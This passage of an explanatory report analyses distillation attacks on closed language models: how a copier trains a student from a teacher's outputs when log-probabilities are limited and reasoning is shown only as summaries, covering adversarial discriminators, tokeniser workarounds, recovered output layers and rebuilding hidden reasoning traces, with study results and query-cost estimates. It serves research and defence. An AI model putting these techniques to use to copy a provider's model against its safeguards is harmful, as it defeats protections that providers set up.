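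A copier might try to score the student's answer one token at a time, by sending the answer so far, asking for one more token and looking for the student's token among the 20 log-probabilities. This works only if the interface continues a partial answer exactly where it stops. A 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 queries and about 500,000 tokens of input, compared with a single query if the interface scored supplied text. If the 308,000 texts in the mathematics experiment averaged 1,000 tokens, scoring them all would take about 308 million queries. If the student's token wasn't in the top 20, the copier would learn only that it was less likely than the twentieth.

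### Imitating the method with text alone

A copier can instead train its own judge. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call their version generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. It uses a second model, the discriminator, which learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator gives each answer a score D, and its loss is

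L = −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)),

where σ converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the teacher's answer scores much higher.

The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The discriminator keeps training on the student's new answers throughout. When the researchers froze the discriminator instead, the student started to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Both models need an initial round of training, in which the student learns from the teacher's text in the ordinary way.

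Chi and colleagues collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat and compared GAD with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then scored the students. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the LMSYS prompts, which come from the same source as the training prompts, and on the Dolly prompts, which don't.

| Model | LMSYS | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 50.0 | 49.1 |
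| Student after fine-tuning | 50.6 | 48.2 |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 49.8 |

GAD did better than fine-tuning for all five students and on all four sets of prompts in the main comparison. It required no extra queries to the teacher, because the discriminator kept reusing the same 200,000 answers.

The scores don't show that a 14-billion-parameter model equals GPT-5-Chat. Only 1.7 points separated the teacher from the undistilled student on LMSYS, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. GPT-4o was also instructed to reward detail, and the GAD student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the fine-tuned student, so some of the gain may come from length. But human judges also preferred the GAD students, which won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost all comparisons.

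GAD's discriminator gives one score for a whole answer, whereas a teacher's log-probabilities give a separate reward for every token. Chi and colleagues compared GAD with fine-tuning but not with on-policy distillation using real log-probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of on-policy distillation GAD recovers, especially on long mathematical problems.

A copier could also ask the teacher to judge the student's answers in words. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes one such method, OVD, and notes that its repeated queries make it expensive. In GAD's main training stage, the student wrote roughly 3.2 million answers (200,000 prompts, eight answers each, two passes). Having the teacher judge them all would take about 17 times as many queries as GAD needs. A provider could also notice a customer asking its model to grade millions of answers.

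### Different tokenisers

Even a complete set of log-probabilities may not match the student's vocabulary, because different model families use different tokenisers, the software that splits text into tokens. If the teacher has a single token for "Canberra" and the student splits it into "Can" and "berra", the student has no single token to which the teacher's probability of 0.704 applies. The student's probability for "Can" also covers other words it might begin, such as "Canada" or "Cannot".

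Incompatible tokenisers are a problem with open models too. Chi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as a teacher for two Llama students. They could have obtained every logit, but they couldn't directly match the teacher's distributions with the students' because the tokenisers differed. Training on text alone still worked, and GAD beat fine-tuning in seven of eight comparisons. The successful mathematics experiments at Thinking Machines Lab avoided the problem because the student and teacher both came from the Qwen3 family.

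A copier can get around the mismatch by adding up log-probabilities over a stretch of text that starts and ends at a token boundary in both tokenisers. If the student gives "Can" −0.2 and then "berra" −0.3, the total of −0.5 is comparable with the teacher's −0.351 for "Canberra". This works for the words in the text but is awkward for the alternatives that make soft labels valuable. The copier can also train a student from scratch with the teacher's tokeniser, if that is public, but then it gives up the head start of a capable open model. Training on text alone avoids the problem, because the student's tokeniser can split the text again.

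### Training with a recovered output layer

A copier that has recovered the teacher's output layer from log-probabilities could build that layer into the student and train only the rest. In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) tried this with distilGPT-2, a six-layer model with 81 million parameters, as the teacher. They froze the recovered layer and trained students with four to eight layers on the teacher's soft labels. The recovered layer differs from the original by an unknown transformation, but this needn't matter, since the student's other layers can learn to produce internal vectors that suit the recovered layer.

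The six-layer student's perplexity was 7.3% higher than the teacher's. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better. The 7.3% measures how well the complete method worked. The published comparison includes no student trained on the same soft labels without the recovered layer, so it can't show whether that layer reduced the number of queries or improved the student.

The absolute figures are also a reason for caution. The teacher's own perplexity was 1,826, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1,826 tokens. The text-only student in the experiments by Anshumann and colleagues had a loss of 2.81, equivalent to a perplexity of about 17. Differences in the texts and tokenisers can hardly explain a hundredfold gap. A student that comes within a few per cent of this teacher hasn't necessarily copied much, because the teacher itself was so uncertain.

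The model's small size also matters. Each of distilGPT-2's six layers has about 7 million parameters, so nearly half of the model's parameters are in the output layer, which shares its weights with the token embedding table. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the output layer is about 2% of the model, so a copier would still have to train almost all of the parameters.

Gharami and colleagues also assumed that each query returns more exact logits than the model has hidden dimensions. DistilGPT-2's hidden dimension is 768, so their method would need at least 769 logits per query, far above OpenAI's limit of 20. The method's second stage also uses logits, so removing log-probabilities would disrupt both stages.

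The teacher's output layer may not help a serious competitor, who would probably start from a capable open model whose own output layer already works with its other layers and tokeniser. Replacing that layer with the teacher's would require the student to use the teacher's tokeniser and produce internal vectors of the same length as the teacher's, and would undo some of what the open model had learned.

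## How much weaker is a student trained on summaries instead of full reasoning?

Hiding the reasoning trace removes some of the text a copier could train on, and most of it on hard problems, whereas hiding log-probabilities removes none. In the comparison with the most complete published results, students trained on shortened traces scored 2 to 9 percentage points lower than students trained on full ones. No one has measured how many extra queries would make up for that loss.

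### What a summary drops

In the baker problem, the summary left out the trace's intermediate results, its mistake about the 4 loose rolls, the correction and the final check. Each might help a student in a different way.

Intermediate results matter because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. After "160 − 40 =", a student has one easy subtraction left. If it instead learns to go straight from the problem to "120", it has to multiply, add and subtract a quarter before it writes the first token of the answer. Training can still make the student more likely to write "120", but it may only be memorising the answer to that problem.

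Failed attempts and corrections, such as "But the 4 loose rolls count too", show a student what to do after a mistake. A student that has only seen clean solutions has no such examples to follow when it goes wrong, a weakness that on-policy distillation also addresses. But fine-tuning makes every token in the trace more likely, including the mistake, so the student also learns to leave out the loose rolls. Full traces help only if the student gains more from learning to recover than it loses from learning the errors.

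A check, such as confirming that three quarters of 160 is 120, gives the student a chance to catch an error before it answers. Long traces also show how much effort the teacher put into an approach before giving it up. A summary might include the teacher's switch from factoring to substitution but leave out the reason for it.

Students can learn to check their own work and try alternative approaches by imitation alone. According to the newsletter TheSequence, DeepSeek fine-tuned open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on roughly 800,000 examples generated by R1, including false starts and self-corrections. The 7-billion-parameter student picked up both habits, although DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on these students. This doesn't show how well the same students would have done with summaries.

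### Full, shortened and missing traces

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) compared students trained on full traces, shortened traces and answers alone. The teachers were two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, which worked through about 311,000 questions, mostly multiple-choice questions on medicine and mathematics. The researchers kept only traces that led to correct answers, which left 283,335 from Qwen and 281,911 from gpt-oss.

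Two other models then rewrote every trace, with instructions to keep the essential steps, the key insights and the final answer. Llama-3.3-70B shortened the Qwen traces to 14% of their original length on average, and Ministral-3-14B shortened them to 9%. A rewritten baker trace might read: "13 × 12 + 4 = 160. A quarter is 40, so 120 remain." It keeps the intermediate results and drops the mistake, the correction and the check.

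The table gives the percentage of test questions that three students answered correctly after training on the Qwen teacher's output. The researchers trained the students with LoRA, which learns only a small correction to the model's matrices. For the fourth row, they cut off each full trace at the length of its Ministral version.

| Training text | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
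| Full trace and answer | 52.8 | 65.7 | 86.2 |
| Trace shortened by Llama, and answer | 50.6 | 62.0 | 83.0 |
| Trace shortened by Ministral, and answer | 50.0 | 62.1 | 81.5 |
| Beginning of the full trace, and answer | 47.9 | 41.7 | 82.6 |
| Answer only | 39.0 | 59.0 | 78.1 |

The researchers also tried the gpt-oss teacher, a fourth student (gpt-oss-20B) and fine-tuning all the parameters. Students trained on full traces beat those trained on shortened ones in all 28 comparisons, by between 2.2 and 8.5 points. The researchers trained each combination only once, so the exact size of any one gap is uncertain, but 28 results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

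Griot and colleagues report that students trained on shortened traces keep up to 96% of the accuracy they get from full traces. The lowest figure in their results is 89%. These percentages overstate the value of shortened traces, because a student can answer many of the questions without learning anything from a trace. The Qwen3.5-9B student trained only on answers keeps 91% by the same measure.

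The answer-only score is a better baseline. For Qwen3.5-9B, full traces add 8.1 points to it and Llama-shortened traces add 4.9, or 60% of the full-trace benefit. Ministral-shortened traces give 42% of that benefit. As a student, Llama-3.1-8B gets about 45% of the benefit from either shortened version, and the smallest student gets at least 80%. Griot and colleagues suggest that a very small model has too little capacity to imitate long reasoning, so it loses less when the reasoning is shortened.

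Training loss was a poor guide to these differences. A Qwen3.5-9B student trained only on answers finished with a lower loss than one trained on full traces (0.289 versus 0.314) but did much worse on the tests. Every student also had a lower loss when trained on the beginnings of traces than when trained on the Ministral versions, but its test score was usually lower too.

The answer-only results probably exaggerate what a copier would lose. These students learned to reply with two to four tokens, such as a letter or a number, so they didn't write out any reasoning in the test either. They may have made some of their errors because they had no room to work out the answer. Commercial models usually explain their answers, as GPT-5 mini did with the formula for the fruit problem, and a copier can train on the explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters on answers alone, training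 broke down. The smallest student kept writing until it hit the token limit on almost every question, and scored 0.1%. Because the training method failed, that score is weak evidence of how much a trace helps.

### Why the loss depends on the subject

The averages hide large differences between subjects. The next table breaks down the results for the Qwen3.5-9B student.

| Training text | Mathematics | Medicine | Science |
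|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace and answer | 94.3 | 75.5 | 94.5 |
| Trace shortened by Llama, and answer | 90.4 | 71.5 | 92.8 |
| Trace shortened by Ministral, and answer | 88.9 | 69.5 | 93.2 |
| Beginning of the full trace, and answer | 61.2 | 71.8 | 93.8 |
| Answer only | 31.9 | 65.3 | 91.1 |

In mathematics, training on the full reasoning raises the student's score by 62 points, and the Llama-shortened traces provide 94% of that gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from material that survives shortening, such as intermediate results. The failed attempts and checks add about 4 points. Cutting the trace off lowers the score by 33 points, probably because the calculation often stops before it reaches a result.

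In medicine, training on the full trace adds only 10 points, but training on the Llama-shortened version achieves just 61% of that gain. Griot and colleagues think this is because medical traces are dense with facts such as drug names and dosages, so less can be safely removed. Training on the beginning of a trace works about as well as training on a rewritten version. In science, the choice of training text makes little difference, since even the answer-only student scores 91.1%.

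So the wording of a provider's summary matters. Anthropic's example for the greatest common divisor includes every division and remainder, so training on similar summaries should be much like training on the shortened traces. The invented baker summary describes the steps but leaves out the numbers. A student trained on thousands of summaries like this would probably score between 32% and 90% in mathematics, and this experiment can't narrow the range.

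The rewriting models' task also differed from that of a provider's summariser. They were given the question, the full trace and the correct answer, and instructed to preserve the reasoning. A provider writes summaries for customers, and may want to conceal details that would help a copier. A student is therefore likely to learn less from a provider's summary than from a shortened trace of the same length. The copier may make up some of the difference by also training on the explanation in the model's answer, which the students in this experiment didn't have.

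The tests also contain few of the problems where long traces should matter most. Qwen's traces were longest on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where they averaged 18,734 characters, compared with 1,750 on easy arithmetic problems. But GPQA Diamond supplied only 135 of the 283,335 training examples and none of the test questions.

### Longer reasoning or better reasoning?

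Students imitate both the content and the length of their training texts. The Qwen3.5-9B student wrote an average of 1,827 tokens per test question after training on full traces, and 223 after training on the Llama-shortened ones. The full traces also gave it about six times as much training text, although the number of examples was the same. The advantage of full traces could come from better habits, more training text or longer reasoning on each test question. Griot and colleagues' main comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

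Errors introduced by the rewriting could also explain the gap, so the researchers had gpt-oss-120B compare each shortened Qwen trace with the original. It rated about 98% of them as faithful. That leaves too few unfaithful traces to easily explain the whole gap, though the judge was a language model and could have missed some.

Longer reasoning traces don't necessarily train a better student, especially if the student can't finish similarly long reasoning within its token limit. The researchers stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens, and the Llama-3.1-8B student trained on full Qwen traces reached that limit on 15.4% of questions. It scored 45.8% in mathematics, compared with 58.1% after training on the Llama-shortened traces. The gpt-oss teacher's full traces were about half as long as Qwen's. After training on them, the same student scored 70.4% overall, 4.7 points more than with the Qwen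 traces, and reached the limit less often.

### OpenAI's comparison

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI described a comparison of students trained with and without exact reasoning traces. This comparison is closer to a real copier's situation because it used OpenAI's own summaries. The visible outputs also included final answers and tool interactions.

The training tasks covered programming and defensive computer security, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After supervised fine-tuning, the students given exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. Two other press accounts, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* and IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, report the same result.

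The result became less clear-cut after OpenAI continued training with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO reports that the trace-trained student stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested, and that the other student won with less. Asianet Newsable writes that the advantage persisted at higher inference budgets, or more computing per problem. This is compatible with OKDIARIO's account but leaves out the reversal at lower budgets. OpenAI's description confirms the setup of the comparison, but the evidence for the results comes from these press accounts.

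The length of the students' reasoning could explain the reversal. A student that has learned to write 1,800 tokens will often run out of room with a limit of 500, while one that has learned to write 200 will usually finish. With a large budget, the first student can complete its checks and corrections. Griot and colleagues saw something similar when Llama-3.1-8B hit the token limit. This explanation is only plausible, though, because it's unclear from the press accounts whether OpenAI's larger budgets allowed longer reasoning, more attempts or both.

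Reinforcement learning may also have narrowed the gap by teaching both students to check and correct their work. A student that practises on problems with checkable answers can learn these habits without seeing them in a teacher's trace. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 model learned to reason this way, with no earlier training on reasoning traces. The gap after fine-tuning therefore overstates how much training on summaries weakens a rival's final model if the rival follows distillation with reinforcement learning.

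Hiding traces might make less difference for programming and security than for a hard mathematics problem, where nearly all the trial and error happens in the trace. When a model fixes a program, the customer can see much of the trial and error in the tool interactions. For example, the model runs the tests, two of them fail, and it edits a file and runs the tests again. A student trained on that record still gets a failed attempt and a correction, but not the reasoning behind the edit.

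OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, OKDIARIO reports. The student trained on full traces did better at the largest computing budget, which gives some support for this, since someone attacking a valuable system may be willing to spend heavily on computing. But the student trained on summaries did better at smaller budgets, which is evidence against OpenAI's interpretation for attackers with less money.

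### Missing figures and the developers' interest

Press accounts of OpenAI's study give the direction of the effect but not its size. They include no scores, model names or numbers of training examples, so "usually better" could mean a lead of one point on most tests or twenty points on all of them. The number of runs, the size of the student and the length of the summaries compared with the traces are also unconfirmed. Longer summaries would make the visible outputs more useful and the gap smaller.

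OpenAI also has an interest in the answer. It hides its traces, and a finding that traces help copiers justifies the inconvenience to customers, who have complained about similar restrictions elsewhere. It released the study alongside an account of its new defences and of campaigns to copy its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also raises OpenAI's concern about copied models without safeguards. Both companies may be right, but they also sell models that rivals would like to copy cheaply. Because the reversal after reinforcement learning is inconvenient for OpenAI's case, its disclosure makes the rest of the result somewhat more believable.

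Griot and colleagues, by contrast, work at a Belgian university and a company called Sophont, and they used open models whose traces anyone can read. They wanted a cheaper way to train students, so the most useful finding for them would have been that shortened traces work just as well, but full traces were better every time. Their results are stronger evidence than OpenAI's that full traces help, though OpenAI's are more relevant to whether the advantage survives further training.

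Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Section 5.1.1 of the report contains a distillation evaluation, but its results are unconfirmed, and so is whether it compared full traces with summaries. The evaluation therefore can't yet be used to resolve the differences between the other two studies.

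### From test scores to query numbers

None of these results shows how many times more queries a copier would need with summaries than with full reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs a copier can obtain, but gives no figures. Griot and colleagues used the same questions for every kind of training text and didn't vary the number of examples.

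With 283,335 examples, the Qwen3.5-9B student scored 86.2% on full traces and 83.0% on the Llama-shortened ones. How many shortened examples a copier would need to close this 3.2-point gap depends on how quickly the score rises with more data. If every doubling added 3.2 points, the copier would need about 567,000 examples, a query ratio of 2. If every doubling added 1 point, it would need about 2.6 million, a ratio of about 9. If the score stopped rising below 86.2%, no number of shortened examples would be enough. The published results are consistent with all three possibilities.

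Imitation alone may never close the gap. More text can make up for missing log-probabilities, but summaries leave out the same kinds of material every time. A student trained on a million summaries would become very good at writing them but would still have no example of a long calculation that goes wrong and is then corrected. More questions could teach it more facts and methods, which might raise its test score even without such examples. To do better, a developer copying the model would have to reconstruct the missing steps or have the student discover them through reinforcement learning.

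A copier that needs more queries also needs more questions. Griot and colleagues started with about 311,000 questions whose answers they already knew and discarded the ones the teacher got wrong. Hiding the trace doesn't make this filtering harder, because the final answer is still visible. But to double the data, the copier would have to find another 311,000 questions with known answers or rely on answers it can't check.

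On AQUA-RAT, which supplied most of the mathematics questions, the Qwen teacher wrote an average of 3,427 tokens per question, and the Llama-shortened trace had 340. If a provider charged for the hidden reasoning and returned something like the shortened trace, the copier would pay for about ten times as many reasoning tokens as it received. The copier would lose much less teaching value, since the shortened traces gave the Qwen3.5-9B student 94% of the benefit in mathematics. Training that student on them also took 0.8 hours instead of 2.7, so the copier would recover a little of the extra cost.

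## Can a copier rebuild the missing reasoning or do without it?

A copier who receives only an answer and a summary can have a second model write out the missing working, which researchers call trace reconstruction or trace inversion. In the baker problem, the copier knows that the answer is 120 and that the solution added the loose rolls before subtracting a quarter. A modest model can fill in the rest: 13 × 12 = 156, 156 + 4 = 160, a quarter of 160 is 40, and 160 − 40 = 120. Neither the answer nor the summary reveals that the original trace first arrived at 117, though the second model might produce a similar mistake.

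The rebuilt trace only has to teach the student to solve problems, so it doesn't have to match the hidden one. The second model can also be much weaker than the closed model, because explaining a known answer is usually easier than finding it. But if a problem is too hard for the second model even when it is given the answer, it will probably write plausible but wrong reasoning, or just assert the answer.

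### A model trained to write the reasoning

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a model to rebuild missing reasoning. They took 10,000 questions from a public collection, along with an open model's full traces and answers, and used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise each trace. They then fine-tuned another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to produce each full trace from the question, answer and summary.

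They then gave this model the summaries and answers that a target model had returned for 10,000 other questions. They trained a separate version for targets that return no summary.

One target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Its summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens, and the full traces were typically about 4.2 times as long, judging by the token counts that OpenAI reports for billing. The researchers wrote their summarising instructions to imitate the style of these summaries, and their own summaries had a median length of 537 tokens.

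To compare rebuilt traces with true ones, the researchers used DeepSeek's R1 as the target. In the more realistic version of the test, the rebuilding model had learned only from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which is far weaker than R1. Its traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for R1's, and scored 52.8 on a measure of shared tokens that runs from 0 to 100. Any two texts about the same problem share many words, so this score doesn't mean the model recovered half of the reasoning. A Qwen model that was asked to write the traces without being trained for the task produced about 1,000 tokens per question and still scored 35.4.

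Student scores are a better test. The next table gives the percentage of questions that two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered correctly after training on various texts, with GPT-5.4 mini as the target. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| Training text | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
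|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Traces rebuilt with help from the weak open model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| The weak open model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Traces rebuilt with help from R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

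Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on rebuilt traces and 16.4% after training on summaries and answers. But Llama had scored 42.1% before any training, so the summaries and answers made it worse, and the rebuilt traces improved it by about 10 points. For Qwen, with the weak open model, the gain over the untrained score was 2 points on MATH500 and 3 on JEEBench.

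The damage may have come from the style of the summaries. In one example, GPT-5.4 mini's summary of a vector problem lists quantities to compute and equations to solve, in order, but contains no calculation. A student trained on such text could learn to list steps without carrying them out. The rebuilding model turned the same summary and answer into a long worked solution.

Removing the summary made rebuilding less effective but didn't stop it. With help from R1, the students' scores on these two tests fell by 2 to 5 points when the rebuilding model received only GPT-5.4 mini's answers.

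GPT-5.4 mini's true traces weren't available for comparison, but R1's were. With R1 as the target and the weak open model as the helper, Qwen scored 71.8% on MATH500 with rebuilt traces and 72.2% with true ones. On JEEBench it scored 36.3% with rebuilt traces and 43.7% with true ones, which the researchers describe as a match despite the 7-point gap. Llama scored 9 points lower with rebuilt traces than with true ones on MATH500, but no lower on JEEBench.

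Rebuilt traces sometimes worked better for training than R1's own when the rebuilding model had itself learned from R1. Llama scored 62.0% on MATH500 after training on traces rebuilt from answers alone, and 59.6% after training on R1's traces. The researchers suggest that R1's traces contain dead ends that hinder a student's learning, while a model given the answer writes cleaner reasoning. This seems to conflict with Griot and colleagues' finding that full traces always beat shortened ones. Both results could be right if students need every step of a calculation more than they need the teacher's mistakes.

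The method didn't work well for programming. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, Llama's score fell from 13.1% to about 10% after training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini. Training on R1's true traces also lowered Llama's score, so the rebuilding wasn't the only problem.

### An untrained model, followed by reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues used a simpler method. They gave each summary to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with no special training for the task, and asked it to write out a natural solution. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B, the base version of the same model, first on these solutions and then with reinforcement learning.

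They began with an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they could compare rebuilt traces with the true ones. The teacher answered about 8,000 mathematics questions, and another model summarised its reasoning, keeping the key results but not the full derivations. The table shows the student's scores. GSM8K contains school-level problems, and the other two tests are harder.

| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
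|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Rebuilt traces | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Rebuilt traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Full traces, after a second round of both | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| Rebuilt traces, after a second round of both | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

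After distillation alone, the student with rebuilt traces was behind on every test. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap on the two harder tests but left a 12-point gap on GSM8K, where this student also did worse than one that had skipped distillation. Javaheri and colleagues give more weight to the harder tests because copiers are likely to target problems on which the teacher is far ahead. A second round with harder questions closed the GSM8K gap, but gaps of about 2 points then appeared on the harder tests. Those two tests draw on the same collection of problems, so they aren't independent evidence, and 2 points on MATH500 is only about ten questions.

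The researchers' other measurements suggest why reinforcement learning helps so much. They sampled many answers to each question and checked whether at least one was correct. Distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve at least occasionally. An imperfect trace may therefore be good enough if it helps the student succeed now and then, because reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

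Both the summaries and the rebuilt reasoning were necessary. When the small model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, training on those solutions gave no benefit over reinforcement learning alone. Training directly on the summaries raised the student's score at first, but that gain disappeared after reinforcement learning.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries and answers that each company's API returned. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they also trained students on full traces obtained through a separate attack. Students trained on rebuilt and full traces performed about equally well after reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, students trained on rebuilt traces did slightly worse than those trained on full traces for GPT-5 mini, and better for Claude. The researchers had no full Gemini traces for comparison.

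But this experiment may not have been sensitive enough to show what a more capable student would lose. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on full traces scored 17.2% on MATH500 with GPT-5 mini as the teacher and 18.6% with Claude. A student of the open 14-billion-parameter teacher had scored 19.4%. If a 3-billion-parameter student gains nothing from a much stronger teacher's full reasoning, it can't lose much when that reasoning is hidden. The questions were also fairly easy, and they included the fruit problem, whose full solution appeared in GPT-5 mini's summary.

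Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics and small models, and they avoided the companies' most capable models. They lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on anything larger than 3 billion parameters. Their main result also depends on a single student model. Qwen2.5 students scored the same whether they learned from full traces, rebuilt traces or neither, and two models from other families performed too poorly to be useful.

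### How this compares with OpenAI's finding

In OpenAI's November comparison, reinforcement learning likewise reduced the advantage of full traces, though the student trained on full traces stayed ahead with the largest computing budget. Javaheri and colleagues gave each student a small budget of one answer of at most 2,048 tokens, so they wouldn't have seen an advantage that appears only when a student can reason at length or make many attempts.

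OpenAI's other student models also learned from the visible outputs without any rebuilt reasoning. A copier who rebuilt the reasoning first might train a better student, especially on tasks where the summaries are vague. Nobody has tested this on computer security, the subject OpenAI studied.

### Rebuilding from the answer alone

A company could respond by removing the summary as well. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, trained one model to rebuild reasoning from the question and the visible answer, whichever model the answer came from. For each of 433 programming problems, they collected answers and true traces from four open models. They also had each of the four models write a substitute trace for every answer. That produced 6,928 pairs, each with a true trace and a substitute for the same answer. They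 trained Qwen3-4B to prefer the true one, using the loss

L = −log σ(β × (log[R(t⁺)/R₀(t⁺)] − log[R(t⁻)/R₀(t⁻)])).

Here t⁺ is the true trace and t⁻ is the substitute. R is the probability that the model gives a trace, and R₀ is the probability it gave before this training. β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start R equals R₀, so the loss is 0.69, and it falls as true traces become more probable relative to substitutes. This is meant to teach the model which kind of reasoning goes with which kind of answer.

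They then rebuilt traces for up to 5,000 mathematics questions per teacher and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on those traces. The rebuilding model's training data included nothing from the fourth teacher, MiMo.

| Teacher | GSM8K, rebuilt | GSM8K, true | MATH500, rebuilt | MATH500, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 57.9 | 49.3 | 33.2 | 23.0 |
| Kimi | 53.3 | 56.9 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| GLM | 52.6 | 48.4 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
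| MiMo | 49.6 | 54.0 | 22.6 | 18.6 |

Rebuilt traces gave higher scores in six of these eight comparisons. With DeepSeek as the teacher, even 1,250 rebuilt traces gave higher scores on both tests than 5,000 true ones, which would imply a query ratio below a quarter. This is probably because the student learned badly from true traces. Griot and colleagues also found that very small students gain less from long reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues started from the same Qwen model and reached 54.2% on MATH500 through ordinary distillation from an open teacher, although the untrained model also scored higher in their tests.

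The results on other subjects are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues report that rebuilt traces worked better than true ones for all four teachers on GPQA's science questions. But each question has four options, and every student scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The differences may reflect only how often a student gave an answer in a recognisable form.

Rebuilt traces also helped when the teacher was a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Compared with training on Luna's answers alone, they raised the student's score from 42.8% to 51.8% on GSM8K and from 23.4% to 29.8% on MATH500. This is evidence that a copier can do better than training on the answers as they are, but it doesn't show how much the hidden reasoning would have added.

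*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) makes a stronger claim about programming, that a student model can learn more from generated reasoning than from the reasoning that came with the teacher's answers. Wang trained a model to write reasoning in the style of Qwen models, on the theory that a Qwen student learns most easily from its own family's style. A second model learned to tell genuine Qwen traces from generated ones, and the two trained against each other for five rounds. Wang then trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples with answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With the generated reasoning, the student scored 68.3% on the coding test HumanEval+ and 59.5% on another, MBPP+. With the reasoning that came with Fable 5's answers, it scored 64.6% and 52.4%.

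This is weak evidence that rebuilt traces beat true ones. Wang calls the original reasoning real, but also writes that no provider supplies real traces. Anthropic's interface returns summaries, so the comparison was probably between rebuilt traces and summaries. The HumanEval+ difference is six of 164 problems in a single run. During training, the comparison student's score on that test fell from 66% to 34%, then rose to 65%. Wang is also promoting a service that supplies rebuilt traces.

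Both projects tested their own versions of Zhang and colleagues' method and got poor results. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it raised the student's GSM8K score by only about 1 point with DeepSeek's answers. In Wang's, the trained student scored 3.7% on HumanEval+. Each project was promoting an alternative, so neither test is neutral, but the results suggest that the original method is sensitive to how it is set up.

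### Using an open model's reasoning instead

A copier can skip the closed model and train on traces from an open-weight model such as R1. In Zhang and colleagues' results, this worked about as well as rebuilding GPT-5.4 mini's traces with R1's help. Qwen did better on MATH500 with the rebuilt traces and equally well on JEEBench with either set, while Llama did better on both benchmarks with R1's own traces. R1 scored 91.6% on MATH500 and 87.1% on JEEBench, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 mini. Hiding GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning therefore protected little that a copier couldn't get from R1.

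Open traces are a poorer substitute when the closed model is much better than any open one. Training Qwen on the weak open model's traces lowered its scores on both tests, whereas using the same traces to train a rebuilding model raised Qwen's scores slightly. An open model also can't supply correct reasoning for problems it can't solve. For those, the closed model's answers would be valuable even without its traces.

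Wang found that Qwen3.8-Max, whose traces are available to customers, was a much worse teacher than Fable 5. The student trained on Qwen3.8-Max's traces and answers scored 47.0% on HumanEval+ and 24.6% on MBPP+. But this student often got stuck repeating itself, so some of the shortfall may reflect failed training.

A copier can also combine the two sources. Zhang and colleagues raised Llama's JEEBench score from 15.5% to 19.9% by adding R1's traces to those rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini, which required no extra queries to OpenAI.

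### Using the closed model as a grader

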